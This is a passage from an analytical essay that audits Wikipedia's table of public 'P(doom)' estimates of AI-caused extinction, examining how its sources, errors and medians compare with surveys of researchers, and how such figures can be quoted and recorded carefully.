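Three entries are hard to classify. Paul Christiano's cites both a newspaper article and his own blog post, and Roman Yampolskiy's cites both a Business Insider article and his post on X. Classifying them by their first reference would put both under press reports, bringing that category to 17. Shane Legg's source is a set of written answers to someone else's questions, so it only loosely counts as a piece of his own. However these three are classified, between 30 and 32 of the 39 entries depend on a recording or a press report.

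The table often cites a later report of a figure instead of its original source. The press report cited for Jan Leike's figure traces back to a podcast, Evan Hubinger's to a post on X and Toby Ord's to a book. At least 19 of the 39 entries were first given aloud: the 15 with recordings as their sources, plus those of Leike, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio. At least 12 were first given in writing. The sources for the other eight (Andreessen, Booch, Khan, LeCun, Newton, Roose, Shear and Yudkowsky) are articles that would have to be traced further, so the number first given aloud could be as high as 27.

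Eight of the table's 15 press citations are to just two articles, published a day apart in December 2023. Six are to a Fast Company article and two are to a New York Times article. A fifth of the table therefore depends on how two journalists handled their material.

Press reports also vary widely in quality. Amodei's figure comes from Axios, whose chief executive, Jim VandeHei, put the question to him at an Axios event. TechRadar gives no quotation to support its sentence about Yann LeCun. Even two competent reports can give an editor different figures. On 3 May 2023, The Independent's headline gave Christiano's figure as a 50% chance of "doom", while Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) gave 10–20% for AI taking over with many or most people dead. The headlines don't conflict, because they are about different events, but an editor who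 read only Fortune that day would have had good grounds for entering 10–20%.

Recordings let a reader hear the person say the number, provided the reader can find the moment. Eight of the 15 references give a time, a chapter or a link to the exact sentence. The other seven (for Aaronson, Critch, Duvenaud, Kokotajlo, Leahy, Mann and Mowshowitz) link to the whole episode, which in Duvenaud's case lasts over two hours.

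### Spoken or offhand

It would be easy to write off the spoken half of the table as things people said without thinking. But plenty of people think hard about a question for years and then answer it on a podcast. Whether a figure is offhand depends on the exchange, and four questions help to decide:

- Did somebody ask for the number, or did the person volunteer it?
- Did the person give reasons for a figure of roughly that size, and not just for being worried?
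- Did they hedge?
- Have they given a similar figure on another occasion?

I would call a figure offhand if it was prompted, came with no reasons and has no known match elsewhere. Hedging is worth recording but is weak evidence either way, because people hedge careful estimates as well as numbers they have just made up. Occasionally the speaker says outright that a figure is offhand, as Victoria Krakovna did when she told her interviewer that her 20% was "off the top of my head", according to If Anyone Builds It.

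The table below applies the test to eight entries whose wording is easy to find.

| Person | Prompted? | Reasons for the figure? | Hedged? | Similar figure elsewhere? | Offhand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destiny | Yes, twice | Hardly any | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Jan Leike | Yes | None | "probably" | None known | Yes |
| Shane Legg | Yes, in writing | None | "I don't know" | None known | Yes |
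| Dario Amodei | Yes, on stage | None in the report | No | Yes, 10–25% in 2023 | No |
| Yoshua Bengio | Probably | Yes, several inputs | "around, like" | None known | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Probably | Yes, for the gap between his two figures | "sort of" | Yes | No |
| Emad Mostaque | Apparently not | Yes, briefly | "a coin toss" | Yes, in 2026 | No |
| Evan Hubinger | No | Yes, no known way to align superintelligence | "I personally think" | None known | No |

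Three of the eight are offhand, and one of those, Legg's, is in writing. He had as long as he liked to compose his answer and used it to say that nobody had a good estimate. Meanwhile Bengio's spoken 20% came with a small calculation. The medium is therefore a bad proxy for the amount of thought. (Three in eight is no estimate for the whole table, since the eight are there because their wording is easy to find.)

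Hubinger's figure is the clearest example of a volunteered one. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* quotes his post, where he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He was responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation, but nobody had asked him for a number. He specified both an event and a deadline. He also called the risk from existing models low, so his figure is about systems that don't exist yet.

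Destiny's entry is at the other end. Destiny is the online name of Steven Bonnell, a political streamer with millions of followers. In February 2026 Shapira, in *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, asked him for "a wild guess" and told him he could be off by a factor of ten. Destiny had already said he hadn't read deeply into the arguments on either side. He asked what counted as doom, over what period, and whether only AI counted, which are the questions a careful list keeper would ask. Shapira gave a rough definition and left the rest to him, so Destiny chose total human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years and said less than 1%.

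Nearly an hour later, Shapira asked for the chance of AI doom in the next twenty years. "I'll up it to five percent," Destiny said. This question covered a fifth as many years as the first and only one cause, so if doom still meant extinction, his answer should have been lower unless he had changed his mind a lot. Elsewhere he said he was 90% optimistic about keeping control of an AI more capable than people, which sounds more like a 10% risk. Near the end he said a single hacking or physically destructive event would raise his figure by twenty or thirty points almost at once.

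Wikipedia's editors entered 5% but left out the twenty years. Their reference is otherwise the most exact in the table, citing the transcript from 0:59:37 to 0:59:52. A reader can verify the 5% in those fifteen seconds, but they don't include the answer he gave at the start.

### Four entries from one programme

Four entries in the table, those for Destiny, Vitalik Buterin, Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud, cite *Doom Debates*, the podcast of Destiny's interviewer, Liron Shapira. They make up a tenth of the entries and more than a quarter of the recordings. Mostaque also repeated and explained his 50% in an April 2026 episode that appears in Shapira's *Doom Debates!* listing, and the negative figure for Roko Mijic that editors later deleted involved an appearance on the show.

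Shapira asks his guests for the number in a regular segment called "What's Your P(Doom)?". He openly aims to make the public aware that AI could soon wipe out humanity, and guests who have seen the programme know which answers will please him. When Destiny reached 5%, for example, Shapira cheered and told him that this was the lower edge of the "sane zone", whereas 2% would have been an insane bet.

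Guests sometimes change their figures. Shapira talked with Liam Robins, who had published a blog post called "My P(doom) is 3.38%. Here's Why", and by the end Robins's figure had at least doubled. The economist Noah Smith returned to the show with a figure ten times his previous one, according to Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. The titles advertise these changes, but a change makes a more interesting title than no change, so the titles don't show how often guests change their figures. Robins's case does show that a figure worked out in writing to two decimal places can change as easily as a wild guess.

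Shapira prompts his guests for a number, but a prompted answer may still be a considered one. Many researchers dislike giving a number and will do so only when pressed, so the question can draw out an opinion they have held for years. The figures from his four guests in the table mostly fit this explanation. Buterin's and Critch's were within five points of ones they had given in 2023. Duvenaud has no earlier figure that I know of, but Doom Debates' *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025) describes him as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on one way in which people could lose control to AI, and much of the long conversation was about that subject. Only Destiny's figure looks offhand, even though the programme invites wild guesses.

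I think the defence works for the rough size of an answer but not its exact value. Shapira would probably agree. He told Destiny that once people reach double digits, it hardly matters for policy whether they say 20% or 80%. He has argued elsewhere that the question yields about one bit of information, namely whether someone takes the risk seriously or is very confident one way or the other. Destiny thought most people understand only 0%, 50% and 100%, and that sophisticated people also understand 25% and 75%.

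The figures in the table are coarse. Apart from the extremes (1% or less, and 99.9% or more), every number in the column is a multiple of five except Buterin's 12%. Christiano's 46% would have been another exception, but the editors rounded it. The number 10 appears in eleven entries. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Treating 10% and 15% as different opinions assumes a precision that few of the speakers meant.

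### Who comes in and who goes out

The 39 entries are also the result of two years of adding and deleting. Six versions of the article show roughly how the list changed, but editors may have added and later removed other people between those versions.

| Version | Entries | Added since the version above | Removed since the version above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 18 | | |
| May 2025 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
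| June 2025 | 33 | 12 | 0 |
| August 2025 | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| March 2026 | 31 | 2 | 4 |
| December 2026 | 39 | 9 | 1 |

Everyone in the November 2024 version was still there in December 2026. Of the 43 people who appear in at least one of the six versions, only four are missing from the latest. People tend to stay on the list whether or not they say anything new, even though anyone can edit the page.

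Most of the growth came in two bursts. In the June 2025 version of *P(doom)*, the references for six of the twelve new entries have the same access date, 31 May, and five others have dates between 23 May and 9 June. One or two editors could have done most of this, so the table may reflect what a few volunteers happened to watch and read in about a fortnight. At about the same time, the heading changed from "Sample P(doom) values" in the May version to "Notable P(doom) values". "Sample" was more accurate, although the sample wasn't random.

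A p(doom) table includes only people who have stated a number, so it favours them over people who describe the risk in words. In June 2025 Lex Fridman interviewed Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, on his podcast. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10%, while Pichai said only that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" and that he expected humanity to rally against it. Fridman has an entry in Wikipedia's table and Pichai doesn't, although Pichai's view matters more for most purposes.

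About a quarter of the entries belong to people known mainly for something other than AI. They include an investor, a former regulator, two technology journalists, two philosophers, a statistician, a software engineer, a cryptocurrency founder and a live streamer. Two of the least obvious choices, the streamer Destiny and the developer known as 15, are also among the best documented. The entry for 15, who founded the voice-generation website 15.ai, cites two of his own posts. He specified the event and the deadline (human extinction by 2100 due to AI) and said he was allowing for human intervention. Very few of the famous researchers in the table were that clear. Readers have to judge a person's authority separately from how well the entry is documented.

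The people who are still missing had given very different answers. Richard Sutton was at 0%, Eli Lifland at about 35–40%, Paul Crowley at over 80% and Mijic below zero. That range does not suggest that the editors were pushing the table towards alarm or reassurance. Sourcing does not explain every omission either, since Crowley's entry in the August 2025 version of *P(doom)* cited the same New Yorker article as Marc Andreessen's entry, which the editors kept.

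More likely, somebody thought a few of them weren't well known enough, since many of Wikipedia's lists of people are limited to those who have their own article. Duvenaud's return to the list fits this explanation. His new entry had the same podcast episode and the same 85%, but his description had grown from "Former Anthropic Safety Team Lead" to a full account of his research chairs in Toronto, seemingly to justify including him.

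The editors also keep some entries current, as a good list should. Between August 2025 and March 2026, they raised Zvi Mowshowitz's figure from 60% to 70% and Buterin's from about 10% to 12% because each had given a new one, and they updated the references to match.

### What Wikipedia's rules require

Wikipedia has several policies that bear on a table like this. They explain some of its strengths and also why certain weak entries survive.

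The policy on *verifiability* requires that readers be able to check a statement against a reliable published source. All 39 entries have a reference, so the table passes the formal test. The policy also requires that the source support the statement, but not that the source be right. LeCun's entry passes because TechRadar does give "<0.01%", although nobody has traced that number to him. Amodei's entry partly fails, because the Axios article supports only the 25% figure.

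A stricter policy covers living people, which means everyone in the table. Editors are supposed to remove poorly sourced contentious claims about them without waiting for a discussion. A claim that someone expects a catastrophe from the product they sell is contentious. The editors who removed Sam Altman's ">50%" in the summer of 2025 acted in line with the policy, whatever their reasons.

*Self-published sources*, such as posts, personal blogs and many podcasts, are generally not allowed, except for what people say about themselves. That exception covers Mostaque's post about his own p(doom) but not Shapira's post about Amodei's figure, so the editors were right to drop Shapira's post.

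Guests on *Doom Debates* are harder to classify because they speak about themselves in a recording that someone else self-publishes. I would allow the recording, since it is better evidence of what a person said than most newspaper paraphrases, but an editor who reads the policy strictly could object. The exception also requires that an article not be based mainly on such sources. Nine entries cite posts or the person's own writing and four cite *Doom Debates*, so about a third of the table depends on self-published material, not counting any other podcasts that may be self-published.

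The table strains the ban on *original research* more than any other rule. Editors may do routine arithmetic, so turning Buterin's 0.1 into 10% was fine. They may not interpret a source in a way that needs judgement, or combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither contains. Writing ">0%" for Altman's "Big enough to take seriously" is an interpretation. Joining Yampolskiy's two figures into a range combines two sources, as did the range of negative numbers for Mijic in the March 2026 version of *P(doom)*. One could also object that a single column headed "P(doom)" implies that all the figures measure the same thing, which no source claims. The article's introduction warns that the predictions concern different outcomes, and I think that is enough to meet the rule but not to protect a reader who goes straight to the table.

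These policies favour independent press reports over people's own posts. That is sensible for most encyclopaedia articles, because people are unreliable sources on their own achievements, but a person is the best source for their own opinion. In this table, the policies end up favouring weaker evidence. LeCun's entry meets them by citing an article that doesn't quote him, while the exact words of Mostaque and Yampolskiy are allowed under an exception.

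### How many entries are wrong

In this error count, a figure is wrong if the person didn't give it as their own estimate in the cited source, and a date is wrong if it is neither when they spoke nor when a source reported the figure. Blank cells, missing time periods and old figures don't count as errors.

| Problem | Clear | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Altman, Amodei, Karnofsky | Hassabis, LeCun, Yampolskiy |
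| Date | Andreessen, Legg, Leike, Mann | Christiano, Ord |

LeCun is in the doubtful column because his figure is untraced, though it may be correct. Christiano and Ord are there because their listed dates are those of press reports, although earlier statements by both men are available. Of the 39 entries, seven (18%) have a clear error, and twelve (31%) have a clear or doubtful one. Counting only errors in the figures, three entries (8%) have a clear error, and six (15%) have a clear or doubtful one.

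The errors vary a lot in how much harm they do, from Mann's two days to Legg's fourteen years.

By the same definition, the March 2026 version had at least five clearly wrong figures in 31 entries (16%): those for Altman, Amodei, Bengio, Mijic and Musk. By December the editors had corrected the figures for Bengio and Musk and removed Mijic, but had introduced the error in Holden Karnofsky's entry. The table seems to have improved, though with numbers this small, finding one more error would change the percentages noticeably.

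Research on scholarly citations provides a rough benchmark. In 2015, Jergas and Baethge reviewed studies that checked citations in medical journals against their sources. They found that about a quarter of the citations misrepresented the source in some way, and about 12% were seriously wrong. Their 2025 update put the total at about 17%, roughly half of it serious. By comparison, an error rate of 8–15% for the figures in a table maintained by volunteers isn't bad. There is no equally good benchmark for Wikipedia itself. Editors can tag a statement as having "failed verification" when the source doesn't support it, but a count of these tags leaves out failures that nobody noticed or chose to tag.

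The comparison makes Wikipedia's table look too accurate, however. The medical studies checked every citation in their samples, while the count above includes only errors that have come to light, in entries where the person's words were easy to find. The 8% is therefore a minimum for wrong figures. Nobody can check a figure against a two-hour recording without playing it, and more errors are most likely to be found in the seven recordings with no timestamp and the eight entries that rest on the two articles from December 2023. The count also covers only one table on one day. The six older and newer versions used here are just the ones somebody stored, so they can't give an average error rate for the article over its lifetime. PauseAI's list is kept by different people in a different way and would need its own audit.

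## Calculating with a list and quoting from it

Wikipedia's table would still give 39 different answers if editors corrected every error in it, and readers tend to want one. The obvious way to get one is to average them and call the result what the experts think, but that average depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with AI, such as which end of a range to use.

### Three medians from one table

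The median is the middle value when the figures are in order. It suits the December 2026 table better than the mean because a few extreme answers can't move it far. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have to be left out, since ">0%" can't be ranked. That leaves 37 people, so the median is the 19th-lowest figure.

Eight of the 37 entries contain an inequality or a plus sign. The simplest treatment is to ignore the sign, so that ">80%" counts as 80% and "<1%" as 1%. Fourteen entries contain a range, and one can use its bottom, midpoint or top. Geoffrey Hinton's entry has both a range and an inequality (10–20% and over 50%). The first calculation uses 10–20% for him.

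- With the bottom of each range, 13 people are at 5% or below and the next eight are all at 10%. The 19th is one of those eight, so the median is 10%.
- With midpoints, 18 people are below 20%, and the 19th is Yoshua Bengio, at 20%.
- With the top of each range, 18 people are at 20% or below, and the 19th is Dario Amodei, at 25%.

Putting Hinton in at 50% instead changes two of the three results.

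| Value used for a range | Median with Hinton at 10–20% | Median with Hinton at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 10% | 10% |
| Midpoint | 20% | 27.5% |
| Top | 25% | 50% |

A writer could therefore report a median of 10% or 50% from the same table on the same day, with correct arithmetic either way. In the bottom row, using Hinton's second figure doubles the median for 37 people from 25% to 50%, because nobody's top figure lies between those two values. When Hinton moves across that gap, Amodei drops from 19th to 18th place, counting from the lowest, and the median becomes the next person's figure, which is 50%.

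Evan Hubinger's ">10%" can have the same effect. Without the sign, his figure is 10%, but with it, the figure could be anything above 10%, up to 100%. If 100% is used as the top of his range, the third median is 50% even with Hinton at 20%.

Errors in the entries also affect the median. Removing Holden Karnofsky, whose 10–90% wasn't his own estimate, leaves 36 people, so the median is halfway between the 18th and 19th figures. With Amodei also corrected to 25%, the 50% in the corner of the table falls to 37.5%, a figure that nobody on the list gave.

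The mean varies less. Using Hinton's lower figure, it is 31% if you take the bottom of each person's range, 36% if you take the midpoint and 41% if you take the top. But hardly anyone's estimate is close to the mean, because most fall into two clusters. By midpoint, 19 of the 37 people are at 20% or below, 15 are at 50% or above, and three are in between.

Even if everyone agreed on how to treat ranges, the figures would still be answers to different questions, so their median is not the middle of opinion about any one event.

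Researchers sometimes compare a list with a survey without calculating an average for the list. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the average answer from a large survey of AI researchers, 14.4%, and then the figures of eleven well-known people, citing Wikipedia and PauseAI among its sources. It doesn't give the dates of these figures or the periods they cover. Using the midpoint of each range, the median of the eleven is 20%, compared with 5% in the survey. The eleven include Karnofsky at 50% and Elon Musk at 10–30%, two of the doubtful figures that Wikipedia's table has since dropped. The text includes a warning that definitions of doom vary, but it labels the survey figure "extinction risk", even though the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose power.

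### Who gets onto a list and who answers a survey

To appear on a list, a person must be well known, have spoken about the risk (usually because somebody asked), and have given a number. Each condition can bias the result. Some people in Wikipedia's table, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, are well known largely because they warn about AI. Interviewers who care about the subject are the most likely to ask for a figure, and Aird noted that sceptics rarely give one. The overall bias is probably upwards, but nobody can calculate its size from the list, because the missing people gave no figures.

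In a survey, by contrast, the organisers define a group, put the same question to everyone in it who will answer, and report all the answers. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers this way since 2016. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it ran that year's survey in October and kept nearly all the questions the same as in 2016 and 2022 so that answers could be compared over time.

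*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A version that added "within the next 100 years" had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. The means are about three times the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Newspapers can make the survey sound mild by quoting the median or alarming by quoting the mean.

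Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In Wikipedia's table, 65% of people are at 10% or more if you use the low end of each person's range, and 84% are if you use the high end.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the next survey, which went to the same kind of researcher. Globaia dates the survey to December 2024 and the paper to 2026, and reports that the median had doubled to 10%, on a question with no deadline. That is a large change in fourteen months. It is also already two years old, so it can't reflect anything that has happened in AI since. (The announcement calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page gives 2,778 respondents for the year before.)

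In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, a difference that can't be seen in a single answer to the combined question.

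| Group | When | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong track records | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | Not given |
| AI experts in the same forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | Not given |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
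| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% | Not given |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Two years or more after the 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of how much the choice of group matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey whose first question came from the 2023 researchers' survey. The audience's mean before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% for the researchers. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. However, the Harvard version of the question added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, and respondents chose from bands instead of writing a number. AI had also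 advanced a great deal between the two surveys. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but the results don't show how much is due to them and how much to who attended.

Using the midpoints of ranges, the median of Wikipedia's table is 20% or 27.5%, which is close to the safety leaders' 25% and at least twice the researchers' latest figure. This may be partly a coincidence, since the table's median moves easily, but it fits what is known about how people get added to the table. Anyone who cites the table as the opinion of "AI experts" is therefore citing a group that looks more like the people at the summit than AI researchers as a whole.

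The surveys have selection problems too. The summit's organisers invited people because they work on existential risk, so most had already decided that the danger was serious, and some attendees didn't share their answers. The researchers' surveys depend on who replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that these surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who are worried may be keener to answer questions about extinction, which would bias the results the other way.

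Wording also affects answers in careful surveys. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates for AI matching people at every task and for AI automating all labour, and the medians were more than 69 years apart, although the two sound similar. If a change of phrase can make that much difference within one survey, differences between podcast answers to unrelated questions are very weak evidence that the speakers disagree.

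A precise question doesn't guarantee a comparable answer either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the risks if development went on as usual, and for five if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophic outcome here could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which humanity would easily survive, so these figures aren't comparable to Hubinger's, though they sound similar. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, so the answers may come from those who care most about the subject.

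A survey is better evidence than a list of what AI researchers think, because readers can see who was asked and what the question was. A list is better for finding out what a particular person, such as Bengio, thinks, because surveys are usually anonymous.

### Objections to quoting the figures at all

When p(doom) became a news story in September 2026, several writers argued that journalists and researchers should stop repeating such numbers. Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She wrote that there is no agreed way to calculate it, and that a method wouldn't help because there are no data to put into it. Averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, made the comparison with Covid. Epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to study and well-tested biology to draw on, but nobody has ever observed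 an extinction caused by AI.

They are right that a p(doom) isn't a measurement, but putting the same belief into words adds no evidence and makes it harder to compare. Casey Newton, at 5%, and Max Tegmark, at over 90%, could both say that AI might cause a catastrophe, and a reader would think they agreed. Gold concedes that percentages are useful for comparing and updating beliefs, although he wants people to give their warnings without numbers.

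The enormous spread of the figures may be a sign that people make them up, as Shendruk thinks, but readers can see the spread only because people gave numbers. A reader who learns that well-informed people's figures range from 0% to 99.9% knows that there is no expert consensus. A single figure in a headline gives the impression that there is one. The fact that numbers can reveal disagreement is therefore a good reason to quote several people who disagree, but a much weaker reason to quote a single figure alone.

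Averages deserve more suspicion than the figures themselves. When a person says "maybe 20%", the hedge and the round number show how rough the estimate is. A median of 27.5% looks carefully calculated, but the decimal comes from taking the midpoint of somebody's range.

A related complaint is that people trust the numbers because of who gave them. Shendruk argues that a famous researcher's p(doom) is supported only by the researcher's reputation, since there are no data behind it. Gold thinks most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, assume that it is an expert estimate. He points out that Hubinger finished college in 2019. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributed the figure to an unnamed "Anthropic safety researcher", so all the authority came from the employer.

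Naming the person and their job helps readers judge how much the opinion is worth, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Hinton and Bengio's decades of experience are in building neural networks, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge signs in their own surveys that AI experts aren't accurate forecasters. No job title gives someone a track record at predicting extinction. A writer quoting them can at most avoid implying one, by saying that somebody "thinks" or "guesses" rather than "found" or "calculated".

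(Critics of these figures can fall into the same traps as everyone else. Shendruk's article has a table of five people's p(doom), and it gives Musk's as 10–30%, the faulty range that Wikipedia had in March 2026.)

Harford, an economist and columnist, asked what such forecasts are for and wrote that many predictions are small talk or bids for attention or reputation. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts often forecast so vaguely that nobody can hold them to account. Tetlock's remedy is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford noted that waiting is not entirely satisfactory when the predicted event would kill everyone.

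The usual reply is that a number at least lets others hold people to what they said. How well this works depends on the number. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If humanity survives the ten years, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. Survival favours the second by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90), which is almost no evidence about who was the better judge. If the first person had instead said 90%, survival would favour the person who said 1% by nearly 10 to 1.

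Readers can test a p(doom) figure against events only if it is high and has a short deadline. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70% chance of human extinction within three years. Human survival until September 2029 would count heavily against that figure, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown before then, because his figure assumed neither. Most of the figures in Wikipedia's table are even harder to test because they have no deadline.

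Tetlock is also involved in a project that tries to get around the problem by having AI systems forecast smaller disasters, starting from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People will be able to observe some of these, and Harford thinks they may learn something about the larger risks from them. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of the world's population at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. There isn't much reason to trust those figures until the forecasters have a track record on smaller disasters.

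People can sometimes be held to a figure before its deadline. If a company head has publicly given a 25% chance of things going really badly, others can ask why he is still building the technology. If he later says 5%, they can ask what changed. A vaguer statement, such as "We take the risks seriously", is compatible with any answer to either question. Being able to question prominent people in this way is probably the best argument for keeping lists of their figures.

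Hinton has called such estimates a wild guess, and anyone who quotes his 10% should include that remark so that readers know how he wants them to take the number. Quoting the remark without the number would leave out part of his opinion, because a person can be very unsure of a probability and still rule some values out, as Hinton did when he called 1% silly.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think the danger is extreme, also object to single p(doom) figures. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they explain that one number hides whether a person thinks catastrophe can still be prevented, so they would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. They also dislike the way people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures "a bit like baseball cards". They think even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the field,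 so they see little point in arguing over whose number is higher.

Some people have stated the conditions behind their estimates. Adam Gleave's three estimates from 2019 depend on how much effort goes into safety, and Paul Christiano's even odds assume development at full speed. Anyone quoting these can include the condition. Most entries have no stated condition, and a quotation can mention that. But only an interviewer who asks a follow-up question can find out what the person's estimate would be if the world slowed down AI development.

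Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports this criticism of both surveys and individual warnings. The neglected subjects include discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This objection is about how much space to give the topic, so a newspaper that accepts it might run fewer stories about p(doom), but it would need to take the same care with those it did run.

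### A sentence for quoting one entry

A usable quotation has five parts: who gave the figure, when, for what event, over what period, and in answer to what. They usually fit into one sentence. This one quotes Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*:

> In a TIME opinion essay on 3 October 2026, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a chance of about 50% that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, without giving a deadline.

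Here "in an opinion essay" takes the place of the question, since it shows readers that Irving chose the subject and the wording himself. For a podcast, the sentence would include the host's question. It also includes a note that Irving gave no deadline, because readers who see no time period tend to assume one.

Wikipedia's entry for Irving also has 50%, but it cites a later post on X, and its footnote adds the condition "If artificial superintelligence is created", which the essay's sentence doesn't state. The difference could matter because if he thought there was an 80% chance of superintelligence, a conditional 50% would mean an overall risk of 40% from it. A quotation should take its wording and date from the same statement. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* uses an interview with Irving instead, and notes that he specified no time horizon "in the cited statement",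 a careful qualification since he may have given one elsewhere.

The same pattern can repair sentences that have already appeared. Shendruk, for instance, wrote of "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030", although she had just quoted Hubinger's words, "within the next decade". A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 would be about 2.4%. Her shorter deadline more than doubles the yearly risk. A repaired version would be:

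> In a September 2026 post on X, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He was responding to a colleague's resignation.

TechRadar's headline of April 2024, "Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity", needs more work. It has no name, date, figure or period, and it turns a probability into a flat prediction. The researcher was Roman Yampolskiy, and his post supports only this:

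The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave his p(doom) as 99.999999% in a post on X on 12 March 2024 that linked to PauseAI's list. He didn't say in the post what he counted as doom or what period the figure covered.

The new sentence is less exciting than the headline, and readers may reasonably wonder how useful the figure is if they aren't told which event it refers to. An editor who shares that doubt can ask Yampolskiy which event he meant or leave the number out.

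Headlines rarely have room for all five parts. Tom's Hardware kept the event and the ten years in its headline, the two parts readers are most likely to guess wrong. A headline can leave out the name if the first sentence of the article gives it.

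## Keeping a list that others can check

A writer can quote an entry properly only if somebody has recorded the event, the period and the question. Wikipedia's table often lacks at least one of these, so every careful reader has to go back to the source to find it. Someone who starts a list, or takes over a neglected one, can do that work once for everybody. Most of the details take a few minutes to write down while the source is open, but far longer to reconstruct two years later.

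### What to record

| Field | What goes in it | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | The whole passage, with its hedges and jokes | Coding half a joke as a forecast, as with Sam Altman |
| Question asked | The interviewer's question, or the post that the person was answering | Crediting a guest with the host's number, as with Jan Leike |
| Event | The outcome in the speaker's own terms | Comparing extinction with loss of control |
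| Horizon | The speaker's words, then the calendar date they work out to | Turning "the next decade" into "this decade" |
| Conditions | Anything the speaker assumed | Quoting Paul Christiano's coin flip without "as fast as possible" |
| Statement date | The day the person spoke, with a time zone for posts | Dating Shane Legg's 2011 answer to 2025 |
| Link with timestamp | The post itself, or the minute in a recording | Relying on a retelling because the recording is two hours long |
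| Archived copy | A stored copy of the page or transcript | Losing the evidence when a page moves or its owner edits it |
| Last check | The date, and where the keeper looked | Taking a recent edit to the page for a recent check of the entry |
| Earlier entries | Old figures with their own dates and words | Merging an old figure with a new one, as in Dario Amodei's 10–25% |

The figure gets a cell too. The keeper should fill it in last and work it out from the exact words, so that a reader who disagrees with the conversion can redo it.

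If a person gave no deadline or condition, the list's keeper should write "not stated" in that cell. A cell should be empty only if nobody has looked yet. When an entry in Wikipedia's table has no footnote, readers can't tell whether the person gave no deadline or no editor recorded it.

It also helps to record the person's job on the day they spoke. A label giving their current job goes out of date, as PauseAI's labels for Lina Khan and Yann LeCun did, and can make the speaker of an old remark seem more senior than they were at the time.

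### Choices that cost time or coverage

The keeper of a list first has to decide whether to include figures that a person is only reported to have given. Globaia excludes them. For 31 of the 39 entries in Wikipedia's December 2026 table, the person's own statement is either the cited source or easy to find. The other eight rest on press articles that somebody would have to trace further, so a keeper who followed Globaia's rule would start without about a fifth of the table. At an hour per entry, tracing the eight would take a day, and some of the original statements would probably still not be found.

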